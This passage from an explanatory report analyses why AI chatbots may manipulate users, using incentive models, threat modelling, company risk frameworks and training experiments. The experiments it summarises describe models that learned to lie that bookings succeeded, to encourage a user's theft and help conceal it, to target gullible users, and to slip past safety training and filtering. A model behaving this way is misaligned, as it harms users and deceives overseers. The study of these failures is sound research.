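The model describes a feed of posts, but it extends naturally to a chatbot that ends every reply with another question. It may understate the harm from such a product because it assumes that users judge correctly, on average, what a visit is worth to them. Someone who mistakes flattery for friendship could keep returning long after the visits have started doing more harm than good. The model also counts only the reflective self's wishes, which is a moral judgement as well as a technical choice.

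### A launch decision in numbers

Suppose a company tests a new version of its chatbot on 1,000 users. It brings 50 extra return visits, each worth $1 to the company and nothing to the users. It also harms ten users, costing each of them $50. The company gains $50 and the users lose $500, so launching the new version would do more harm than good overall.

Whether the company launches depends on how much of the $500 harm it expects to bear through refunds, lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If it bears 5 per cent, the harm costs it $25, it comes out $25 ahead, and it launches. At 10 per cent it breaks even, and above that it does better to keep the old version.

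A strict law may not be enough to change the decision. Suppose courts make the company pay in full for every harm that victims can trace to the chatbot, but victims can trace only one in twenty. The company then expects to pay 5 per cent of the total and launches anyway. To stop it, victims would have to trace more than one harm in ten, or courts would have to award more than double damages. Even victims who can trace a harm may not sue. Hardly anyone hires a lawyer to recover $50, so ten harms of $50 may cost a company less than a single harm of $500.

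Competition can make launching more or less profitable. If rivals are fighting over the same users, a return visit might be worth $3 instead of $1, because a user who drifts away may never come back. The gain from launching then rises from $50 to $150, and the company launches unless it bears more than 30 per cent of the harm. But rivals also give unhappy users somewhere to go. Suppose visits are worth $1, the company has no legal liability, and each of the ten victims would have brought in another $6 of profit. If all ten cancel, the company loses $60, which exceeds the $50 gain, so it should not launch. If only four realise that the chatbot hurt them and cancel, it loses $24 and launching is still profitable.

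These figures are invented, and a real company would not know most of them. A team that never looks for the ten injuries will treat their cost as zero.

### Whether reputation keeps companies honest

One objection is that a company with a reputation to protect bears far more than 5 per cent of the harm it does. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that subscribers pay only for a product that helps them. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* warns that adverts will lead AI companies to manipulate their users, but it also argues that companies selling premium subscriptions will need to earn trust.

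The two-selves model gives some support for subscriptions. An advert-funded platform in the table could raise moreishness to about 0.71 before the user left. If she also paid a fee worth 1 unit per visit, she would leave once it passed 0.6. The reflective self also decides whether to pay the bill, and a company can charge more for visits if it makes them more worthwhile.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a more formal defence of markets. It proves that competition between AI providers can bring a user close to the best possible outcome, even when no single provider shares her goals. One condition is, roughly, that some blend of the providers' goals matches hers. This is plausible if the providers are biased in different directions, as when each favours its own products. It is less plausible if every provider profits from longer use, because any blend of their goals will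 then include longer use too.

The best evidence for market discipline comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 people made decisions in tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. The researchers raised that share to 77 per cent in a second version, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. People were also slightly less keen to use it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

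So companies don't face an unlimited demand for flattery. The ordinary chatbot even drew people with opposite inclinations closer together, which most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had not expected. But the conversations lasted about three minutes and dealt with tasks the researchers had set. People could judge the advice almost at once and had no attachment to the adviser. Reputation should limit flattery well in those conditions, because users can easily see the fault and switch. The same conditions held in April 2025, when users mocked GPT-4o's flattery and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

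Reputation works less well when users cannot see the fault, and it can make matters worse. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a hypothetical company that advertises a highly reliable model and wants users to believe it is equally reliable on their own topic, where it is weaker. A model with strong evidence often contradicts what users expect, while a weaker model has less evidence, so its honest answers stay closer to what they already believe. That caution reveals the weakness. The company can protect its reputation by making the answers bolder than the evidence justifies.

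If users check every answer equally often, this exaggeration shrinks but never disappears. But users may mainly check answers that surprise them. If the gap in checking rates is large enough, the company profits most by moving some answers towards what the user already believes, because she is less likely to check those. This produces sycophancy even though nobody in the theoretical model rewards agreement. Complete honesty is never the most profitable policy for such a company, whatever the pattern of checking. The theory assumes that the company knows where its AI model is weak and can train it accordingly, but real companies may know much less.

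Competition also relies on users' ability to learn from experience. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that compete to recommend products and can exaggerate how well each product suits the user. If nobody keeps track of past exaggeration, every platform may claim a perfect match. The claims then carry no information, and the user might as well choose at random. Keeping a record of each platform's honesty helps, but users learn the truth only about products they have consumed, so assessing each additional platform takes more trials.

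Wider choice can therefore leave people worse off for a while. Suppose someone leaves a platform worth 0.5 per visit to choose among ten that all promise 1, when one is worth 1 and eight are worth nothing. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, she averages at most 0.3 over her first five visits. In their simulation based on Amazon data, tracking honesty reduced the damage from exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on their original platform.

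Even this analysis assumes that people know how good a product was once they have used it. Someone who buys a bad kettle does know, but someone who grows dependent on a chatbot over six months may not, and by then they have told it personal things that they cannot easily transfer to a competitor. Adverts can also be hard to detect. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people often fail to recognise an advert when a model blends it subtly into its answer.

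Subscriptions also put pressure on companies through only a minority of users. Xu and colleagues report that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen weekly users. Free users can leave too, but they have no monthly bill to prompt them to consider whether the product is worth it.

Reputation is weakest as a deterrent when the harm falls on a few people. In the launch example, 990 of the 1,000 users have nothing to complain about, and some will recommend the product to their friends. A newspaper could still damage the company's reputation by reporting the ten injuries, but only if a reporter found the victims and connected their stories.

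## Threat models and maps of harm

Incentive analysis can suggest that a company will launch a harmful product, but it doesn't show how the product would hurt someone. Analysts work that out with a threat model, which sets out who could cause a harm, by what steps, under what conditions, and where someone could stop it. The method comes from computer security, where engineers list the ways an attacker might break into a system before anyone tries.

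### Building a threat model

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case, which is simple enough to serve as a worked example.

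An analyst begins with the actor and the motive. Judging by the message, the caller wanted Biden's supporters to stay at home. The analyst then considers access, meaning the tools and channels the actor can use. This caller needed recordings of Biden, software to clone his voice and a way to place thousands of calls. The tactic was impersonation, and a faked caller ID in the name of a local political official made it more convincing. The targets were voters who trusted Biden, and they were vulnerable because people normally recognise a caller by voice and number.

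The analyst then asks which safeguard was missing. Here, no check on the voice or the number stopped the calls. The calls caused process harm to everyone they deceived, and outcome harm to anyone who stayed home because of them.

The last step is to find points of intervention by asking who could have broken the chain and what that would have required. A voice-cloning company could refuse to clone politicians' voices, but the caller could switch to another tool. A telephone carrier could block calls from faked numbers, which is harder to get around because every call has to pass through a carrier. Election officials could warn voters, though many would hear the warning only after the call.

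Who can intervene also depends on the actor's access to the model. A fraudster using an ordinary chatbot can only type requests, which the developer can train the model to refuse. An operator can write standing instructions, which users never see, that steer every conversation towards a product. If a developer trains the same tendency into the model itself, only a colleague with the authority to block it or an outsider with the authority to inspect the model can do much about it.

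Some harms fit this template badly. Nobody at the companion company that kept Ruth up until one in the morning wanted to hurt her, so an analyst looking for attackers would probably never write a threat model for her case. An analyst who did write one would have to enter a bonus scheme under "motive" and a thumbs-up button under "access".

### Three maps of harmful persuasion

El-Sayed and colleagues start from the person being influenced, so their maps cover accidental harm as well as attacks. They list eight types of harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy. Their examples show that advice about one part of a person's life can harm another. In one, a mental health chatbot persuades an anxious user to spend less time in public places, and the user eventually quits their job and runs short of money. A company that checked only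 for psychological harm would miss the economic harm.

A separate map covers the conditions that make persuasion more likely to succeed or do harm. These include the audience's youth, loneliness, poverty or ignorance of the subject, as well as the setting. Bad advice can be especially harmful in medicine, law or finance, and people are easier to manipulate when they treat a chatbot as a companion. Political manipulation is harder because people rarely give up core beliefs, but the harm is greater if they do.

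The most detailed map sets out six mechanisms of persuasion and the features of a model that contribute to each:

- trust and rapport, which a model can build with flattery or by claiming to depend on the user
- anthropomorphism, or seeming human, for example by saying "I" or having a human name
- personalisation, such as remembering what a user has said and adapting to their mood
- deception, including false claims to expertise
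- manipulative strategies, such as threats, fearmongering or turning the user against other people
- changes to how a choice appears, through defaults, decoys or cherry-picked facts

The mechanisms differ in how much harm they do by themselves. Personalisation alone does little harm, since a good adviser also tailors reasons to the listener. But it makes other tactics more effective, as when a model detects that someone is prone to anxiety and then frightens them.

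We can use the maps to diagnose Ruth's case fairly precisely. She is lonely and talking to a companion chatbot that claims to need her, and the harm is to her mental health and autonomy.

El-Sayed and colleagues chose the mechanisms by reviewing research and holding workshops with academics, and they don't claim the list is complete. Much of the research concerns robots or persuasion between people, so a feature's inclusion in the map is a reason to test it in chatbots, not proof that it works there.

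All six mechanisms are psychological, and organisations appear only in the background. In one example, a romantic companion tells a user that nobody else cares for them as much, "so as to maximise engagement time", but the map of conditions has no entry for how a company earns money or who approves its launches. The maps can explain why a chatbot's plea keeps Ruth awake, but they don't cover the company's reasons for releasing it.

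### Who controls whom

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. An aircraft can crash even when every component works as designed, because a pilot or computer gives the wrong command for the circumstances. OpenAI's checks in April 2025 also worked largely as designed, but the company still released a sycophantic model.

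The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the companion app, a loss would be damage to a user's health, relationships or savings. The hazard is a chatbot that pressures people to stay when they try to leave.

She then draws a diagram of who controls whom. The executives set targets and bonuses for the product team. The product team controls the model by choosing the reward signal and deciding which version to release, and the model influences Ruth. Each controller needs feedback, because nobody can control what they cannot observe. The product team sees ratings and return rates, and the executives see revenue figures, but nobody at the company sees anything about Ruth's sleep or her sister's invitations.

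Next, the analyst goes through the decisions one by one. She asks whether each could be dangerous if someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. For the companion app, the results might include these:

| Who decides | Unsafe decision | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Tie bonuses to the return rate | Whether users wanted to spend the extra time |
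| Product team | Release the version that begs | A sample of late-night conversations |
| Executives | Give nobody the power to delay a launch | The employee's report that the goodbyes feel creepy |
| Support team | Pass on complaints about begging three months late | A count of such complaints, separate from billing problems |
| Research team | End the trial after two weeks | Effects on sleep and friendships that take months to appear |

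Finally, she asks why sensible people would decide this way. Often they misunderstand what they are controlling. The product team believes that users who return are happy, and all the data it receives seems to confirm this. A developer working only from the map of mechanisms might build a classifier to detect guilt-inducing goodbyes. With STPA, the developer would also ask who reads the classifier's output and what that person must do when detections rise.

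STPA has weaknesses when the hazard is manipulation. People disagree about when a warm goodbye becomes manipulative, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, so the analyst has to settle a moral question before she draws anything. An analyst who works for the company may also leave out people she has no authority over, such as the investors whose expectations explain the bonus scheme. STPA helps only organisations that want to prevent the loss. If the executives have read Ruth's conversations and are content with the revenue, better feedback will not change what they do.

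### Harm to institutions

Control and feedback can also fail across a whole country. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat government as a loop in which citizens submit votes, complaints and comments, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public learns the results and responds. They describe seven ways AI could break this loop.

Two of them affect what people believe. If millions of people rely on similar models, they may express a narrower range of ideas (belief homogenisation), and private conversations with a sycophantic chatbot may harden people's existing views (belief reinforcement). Two more come from the volume of content. Officials may receive more AI-written submissions than they can read (congested bureaucracy), and plausible content may become far easier to produce than to check (epistemic flood).

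The remaining three concern authority. Officials may rely on systems whose decisions nobody can properly examine (unauditable authority). Governments that buy AI may also adopt its developers' values (normative centralisation). As AI replaces their work and participation, people may lose leverage over those who govern them (power concentration).

These failures can happen even when no single output is harmful. Suppose officials running a public consultation verify the identity of everyone who comments. If most people use AI to write their comments, a long, well-argued comment is no longer good evidence that its sender knows or cares much about the subject. The officials may then misjudge public opinion even though every comment came from a real person.

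Better training would solve only part of the problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that congestion, flooding and the concentration of power would persist however well developers aligned their models. The methods that developers use to make models safe and helpful can even cause homogenisation, reinforcement and centralisation.

Belief reinforcement is the clearest case of persuasion among the seven failures, and amounts to the April 2025 fault across a whole society. Most of the others matter here because they weaken the public bodies that might otherwise stop a manipulative product. The paper is a working draft, and its argument rests mainly on mechanisms. Its claim that all seven failures are already visible "to varying degrees" would hold even if some were barely visible.

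The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is more cautious about what has already happened, but it lists ways the danger could grow besides training on users' feedback. AI agents, which can act as well as talk, could buy presents for their targets or blackmail them. People who become attached to chatbots may also rely on them for more advice.

Bengio and colleagues found no dependable defence against AI manipulation. Labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't make people harder to deceive. Training a model to be truthful can instead reward subtler deception. Measures against manipulation could also make chatbots less useful for teaching or emotional support.

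The report places manipulation among the risks of malicious use and puts much of its discussion of dependence in a separate chapter on human autonomy. The same model can help a propagandist in one conversation and foster dependence in the next, though the division is convenient. Companies' risk frameworks make a similar distinction, and theirs has larger consequences.

### Manipulation in companies' risk frameworks

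Leading developers publish frameworks that describe the severe dangers they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each risk from low to critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. It also leaves persuasion out of its "research categories", a list of less established dangers such as models that underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would instead handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

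Shyam Krishna, who studies AI policy at the research institute RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He also argued, mainly about AI autonomy, that a company cannot safely defend only against the moves it can describe in detail.

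The sycophantic update of April 2025 soon exposed a gap in OpenAI's plan. The Model Spec did not prevent the update, and the limits on campaigning and the investigations into misuse could not have caught it, because no campaigner or criminal was involved.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI has set graded risk tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after launch may address manipulation better than testing models beforehand.

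This is reasonable for influence operations. Testing the model cannot show whether a propagandist has the accounts and audience to spread its output, while monitoring may reveal several accounts working together. The argument is much weaker for sycophancy, because that fault lies in the model and testers can look for it before launch.

OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation also concentrates on election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its examples of severe harm are incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that kept a million lonely people awake an extra hour every night would probably not qualify. OpenAI tests its models for emotional reliance but does not list it as a systemic risk in this framework.

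Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", resulting in severe harm beyond what would be expected without generative AI.

The company derives such thresholds from threat models. It identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests of manipulation involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). If a model reaches the threshold, the company requires a safety case before releasing it, meaning an evidence-backed argument that the remaining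 risk is acceptable.

This is a more definite commitment than OpenAI's, but Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory, and the framework doesn't name the high-stakes contexts. It treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", which again leaves out a company whose own product manipulates people by accident. The framework recommends giving models that reach the threshold the same protection against theft as models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Google DeepMind decided against more burdensome measures partly because manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself.

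A Google DeepMind provision shows how competition can weaken a safeguard. When the company judges whether a launch is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since its own model would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single launch, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the updated framework, criticises the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgement. The criticism is fair, because the framework leaves launch approval to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. An outsider therefore could not draw a diagram of who controls whom, or tell whether the people who approve a launch are also responsible for its revenue.

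### Is mass persuasion a realistic threat?

Sceptics think that fears of "hyper-persuasion", the power to talk almost anyone into almost anything, are exaggerated. Such fears have a poor record. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that hidden messages in a cinema had increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola, but he later admitted that he had made up the results. Political scientists also doubted the consultancy Cambridge Analytica when it claimed to steer voters with psychological profiles.

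The evidence on AI also supports the sceptics. According to Bengio and colleagues, only about 1 per cent of content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the output widely. Tailoring a message to its reader adds about three percentage points to its effect in some studies and little or nothing in others. Outside the laboratory, people may also hear competing views, which limits the influence of any one source.

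This is a strong argument against the idea that a flood of AI-generated propaganda will change a whole nation's views. It applies less well to a chatbot that people already use, because the chatbot doesn't have to find an audience as a propagandist does, and nobody else is present in a private conversation to disagree. Bengio and colleagues also report that people tend to find AI content more persuasive when they interact with a system for longer and in more personal ways, so brief experiments may understate the effect of a companion chatbot that someone talks to every night.

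Serious harm also doesn't require a large average effect. Suppose a chatbot has no influence on most people but seriously harms one user in 10,000. A study of 2,000 people would have about an 80 per cent chance of including no victims, yet a billion users would include 100,000. On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right to doubt mass political conversion, but we can infer little from that about the danger to people who are isolated or prone to delusions.

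### How often a path is taken

A threat model can show how a harm could occur, but not how often it does. Suppose a harm requires six independent conditions, such as a motivated actor, a vulnerable target and a missing safeguard. If each condition holds half the time, all six hold together in about 1.6 per cent of cases. If each holds 90 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 53 per cent, even though the diagram of the threat model is the same.

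The conditions are also seldom independent. A company that pays bonuses for return visits may also give nobody the power to delay a launch, so multiplying separate estimates could make the harm look much rarer than it is. Counting cases would avoid this problem, but the counts are poor. Bengio and colleagues found that most evidence of harm from AI-generated fakes comes from databases of reported incidents rather than systematic measurement, and people who fall for AI-driven fraud are often too embarrassed to report it.

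## Training experiments: rewarding models for approval, sales and votes

Researchers can also test an incentive's effect by building it into a model's training and comparing the model before and after. Kasirzadeh and Evans did this with a recommender that could only choose among three news sources. A language model has far more ways to please an audience because it can write anything, and later experiments have rewarded language models for approval, sales, votes and engagement.

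### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model replied to simulated users, played by a language model that rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the new version until ratings stopped rising. A company that regularly retrains its chatbot on users' feedback would follow much the same process.

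One of the four settings in the experiments was therapy talk, in which users described a temptation such as drinking or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicine to buy lottery tickets. The trained model told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings" and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

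In the booking setting, the model's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when the model reported it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the advice setting, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online bingo. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In the political setting, the model came to agree strongly with any view, however extreme, though it was already fairly sycophantic before training.

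Most of this behaviour was new and appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times as large, changed in the same way.

The advice setting is the closest test of what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, because the model raised its reward by changing what users did. The booking setting tests a simpler prediction, that a system rewarded for what users see will conceal facts they can't see for themselves. The recommender changed people's lasting tastes, but neither of these settings shows a model doing that. Williams and colleagues therefore call their result "feedback gaming", since the model exploited flaws in how users rate answers without changing how they rate them.

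Theory also predicts that manipulation brings more reward when models are trained to maximize reward over a longer period. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly above the level they saw with one or two turns. They attribute these results to their training method, so the prediction remains unresolved.

### Why a gullible minority is enough

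Because many people who ask for help with an addiction would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement, Williams and colleagues added users who preferred honest advice. Each user came with a background note, like the memory some chatbots keep. Gullible users' notes described them, for instance, as trusting the chatbot even when its advice seemed questionable. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice.

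Even a few gullible users can affect what a model learns. In a hypothetical example, gullible users rate encouragement 9 and caution 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 8. If 20 of 1,000 users are gullible, a model that cautions everyone gets an average rating of 7.90, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. Encouraging only the 20 and cautioning the rest raises the average to 8.02, so training favours it. The gain shrinks as the gullible minority shrinks, but it never reaches zero as long as the model can identify those users.

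Williams and colleagues defend their use of simulated users in the same way. They claim only that some people would rate answers as the simulations do, because people enjoy validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, and can't see errors such as a failed booking. The average user's behaviour hardly matters if a model can find those people.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the model being able to recognise the gullible minority. In the example, each mistaken encouragement loses 6 points, as many as each correct one gains. Even if all 20 gullible users gave the same sign, encouraging everyone who gave it would lower the total score if more than 20 of the other 980 users gave it too.

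Williams and colleagues also tested other signs of gullibility. In one version, the only sign was that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target gullible users even faster than before. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to work out their type from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gullible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. But half the users in these tests were gullible, which left the model far more room for error than a 2 per cent minority would. The tests therefore don't show that a model could pick out such a small group from conversation alone, though a chatbot with months of stored conversations would have much more information to use.

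### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested two common safeguards against this behaviour. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material, it did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have led a developer to think the problem was solved.

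The other safeguard was a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of making them instead. That was worse in one respect, because a traveller who is lied to will eventually discover that she has no ticket, while one who is talked out of booking may never realise that the chatbot discouraged her from going.

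Standard evaluations also missed much of the change. Scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely moved, even when every user in training was gullible. When only 2 per cent of users in the therapy conversations were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original. This makes sense if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users, because a general test contains nothing to trigger it. Testing the model on conversations like those in its training would reveal more, but usually only the developer has them.

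The model's written reasoning was also little help in detecting harmful behavior, because it contained very few malicious plans. When the researchers let the model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

These results were public before OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training in 2025. The experiments used much smaller models and no real users, so they could not have predicted the sycophancy that followed, but they gave a reason to test for it.

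### Competing for customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win contests instead of to gain approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought and chose one.

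El and Zou compared two kinds of training. One taught the model to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, using GPT-4o to flag harmful content.

In the headline results, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.

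The gains and the harms are measured on different scales. A gain is the trained model's win rate in head-to-head contests with the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points, so a gain of 7.5 means the trained model won 57.5 per cent of them. Harms are given as relative increases, often from a very low base. The 188.6 per cent rise took disinformation from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49.

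The headline figures for sales and elections also pair a gain from one model or kind of training with a harm from another. This table matches each gain with the harm found in the same trained model.

| Task | Model and training | Contests won | Harmful messages, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, winning messages | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, with comments | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14.0% |
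| Elections | Qwen, winning messages | 52.4% | 5.70% to 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, with comments | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, with comments | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, with comments | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −28.9% |

The matched figures still support the main finding in sales and elections, though some of the changes are small. On social media, the two models changed in opposite directions. Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

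"Disinformation" is also a narrow measure, counting any figure that does not appear in the source. For example, when an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, one trained model wrote 80. The check would also flag a correct figure from another source and miss a false statement without numbers. The sales check was broader, and flagged a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material.

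El and Zou told the models to stay truthful in every task. In the social media task, for example, the models were told to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that such an instruction will have little effect if only popularity is rewarded. This is the prediction El and Zou test most directly, and most of their results agree with it.

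The researchers also blame competition, but their experiment provides weaker evidence for that. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and they had no comparison group that earned approval without a rival. They also did not train a model on randomly chosen messages, so they can't tell how much of the harm came from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind. That uncertainty matters for Qwen's sales pitches. After training on winning messages, their rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but the model gained no advantage from the extra deception, winning almost exactly half its contests.

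El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the election task but let them train the model to win sales and social media engagement.

### Replacing simulated audiences with real ones

The main weakness of these experiments is that they used language models to simulate the audience. Some of El and Zou's simulated shoppers and voters were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A single model simulated all twenty people, so their responses may have reflected that model's preferences more than real people's responses would.

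El and Zou checked this by repeating the experiments with audiences described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Training still made the models more popular. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 per cent on average, and populist language in elections by 19 per cent. But the average increase in election disinformation disappeared, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The results for sales misrepresentation and populism therefore depend least on the choice of simulated audience.

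They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. The statistical test treated each choice as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Participants saw only the two pitches and never received a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, so the test shows that the persuasion carries over to real people but not whether they would punish the deception.

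Larger experiments with real people have had more mixed results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 people in the United Kingdom who discussed political issues with chatbots. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. With leading commercial models, it increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points.

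So a reward based on real changes of opinion can also make a model less accurate. But training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations, which resembles El and Zou's simpler method, did not significantly increase persuasion and made claims 4.89 points more accurate. Accuracy may have risen because the small models were copying better-informed ones. Rewarding success therefore does not always reduce honesty, and the effect depends partly on the training method.

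Hackenburg and colleagues also found signs that the falsehoods did not cause the persuasion. Chatbots changed more minds when they made more factual claims, and a chatbot that makes more claims may get more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Together with Qwen's unprofitable sales pitches, this suggests that a company could penalise false claims without losing much of the benefit. If so, much of the dishonesty comes from failing to measure accuracy, which is easier to fix than a conflict between honesty and profit.

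At least one company has trained a model on its customers' behaviour. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) report that Meta rewarded a model for writing adverts that people were likely to click. In a ten-week A/B test with about 35,000 advertisers, the model raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7 per cent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of whether the adverts became less truthful, and they discuss creativity, tone and variety as other goals, but not accuracy. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which guards against false claims about their own products. But advertisers also want clicks, and they chose more of the new model's suggestions than of its predecessor's.

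### Changing when the reward arrives

*RLHS* (2025) tested whether rewarding a model for customers' later ratings, instead of their first impressions, would improve its advice in a simulated shop. Training on customers' immediate satisfaction raised ratings, but the value of the advice to customers fell until it was negative. For example, the model learned to claim falsely that a product had 8K resolution. When the model was trained on ratings given after customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, the value of the advice rose throughout training, and the model told customers when a product lacked what they wanted.

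This result supports the economic theory, because the harm shrank once the reward covered more of what customers cared about. It is also the most encouraging result for a company willing to wait for feedback. But later ratings help only if users can recognise the harm by the time they give them, and people who depend on a companion chatbot may not.

Competition can also encourage deception without training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. *Evolving Deception* (2026), which also studies agents bidding for contracts, found that most deceived without any prompting. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more often but did not help them win.

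Training does not always have a clear effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fifty steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in deception. That is a short run, and longer training might have had an effect. But Williams and colleagues saw harm within a few rounds, so how quickly training changes behavior probably depends on the task and on how easily the model finds a lie that earns reward.

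### Learning what the grader wants

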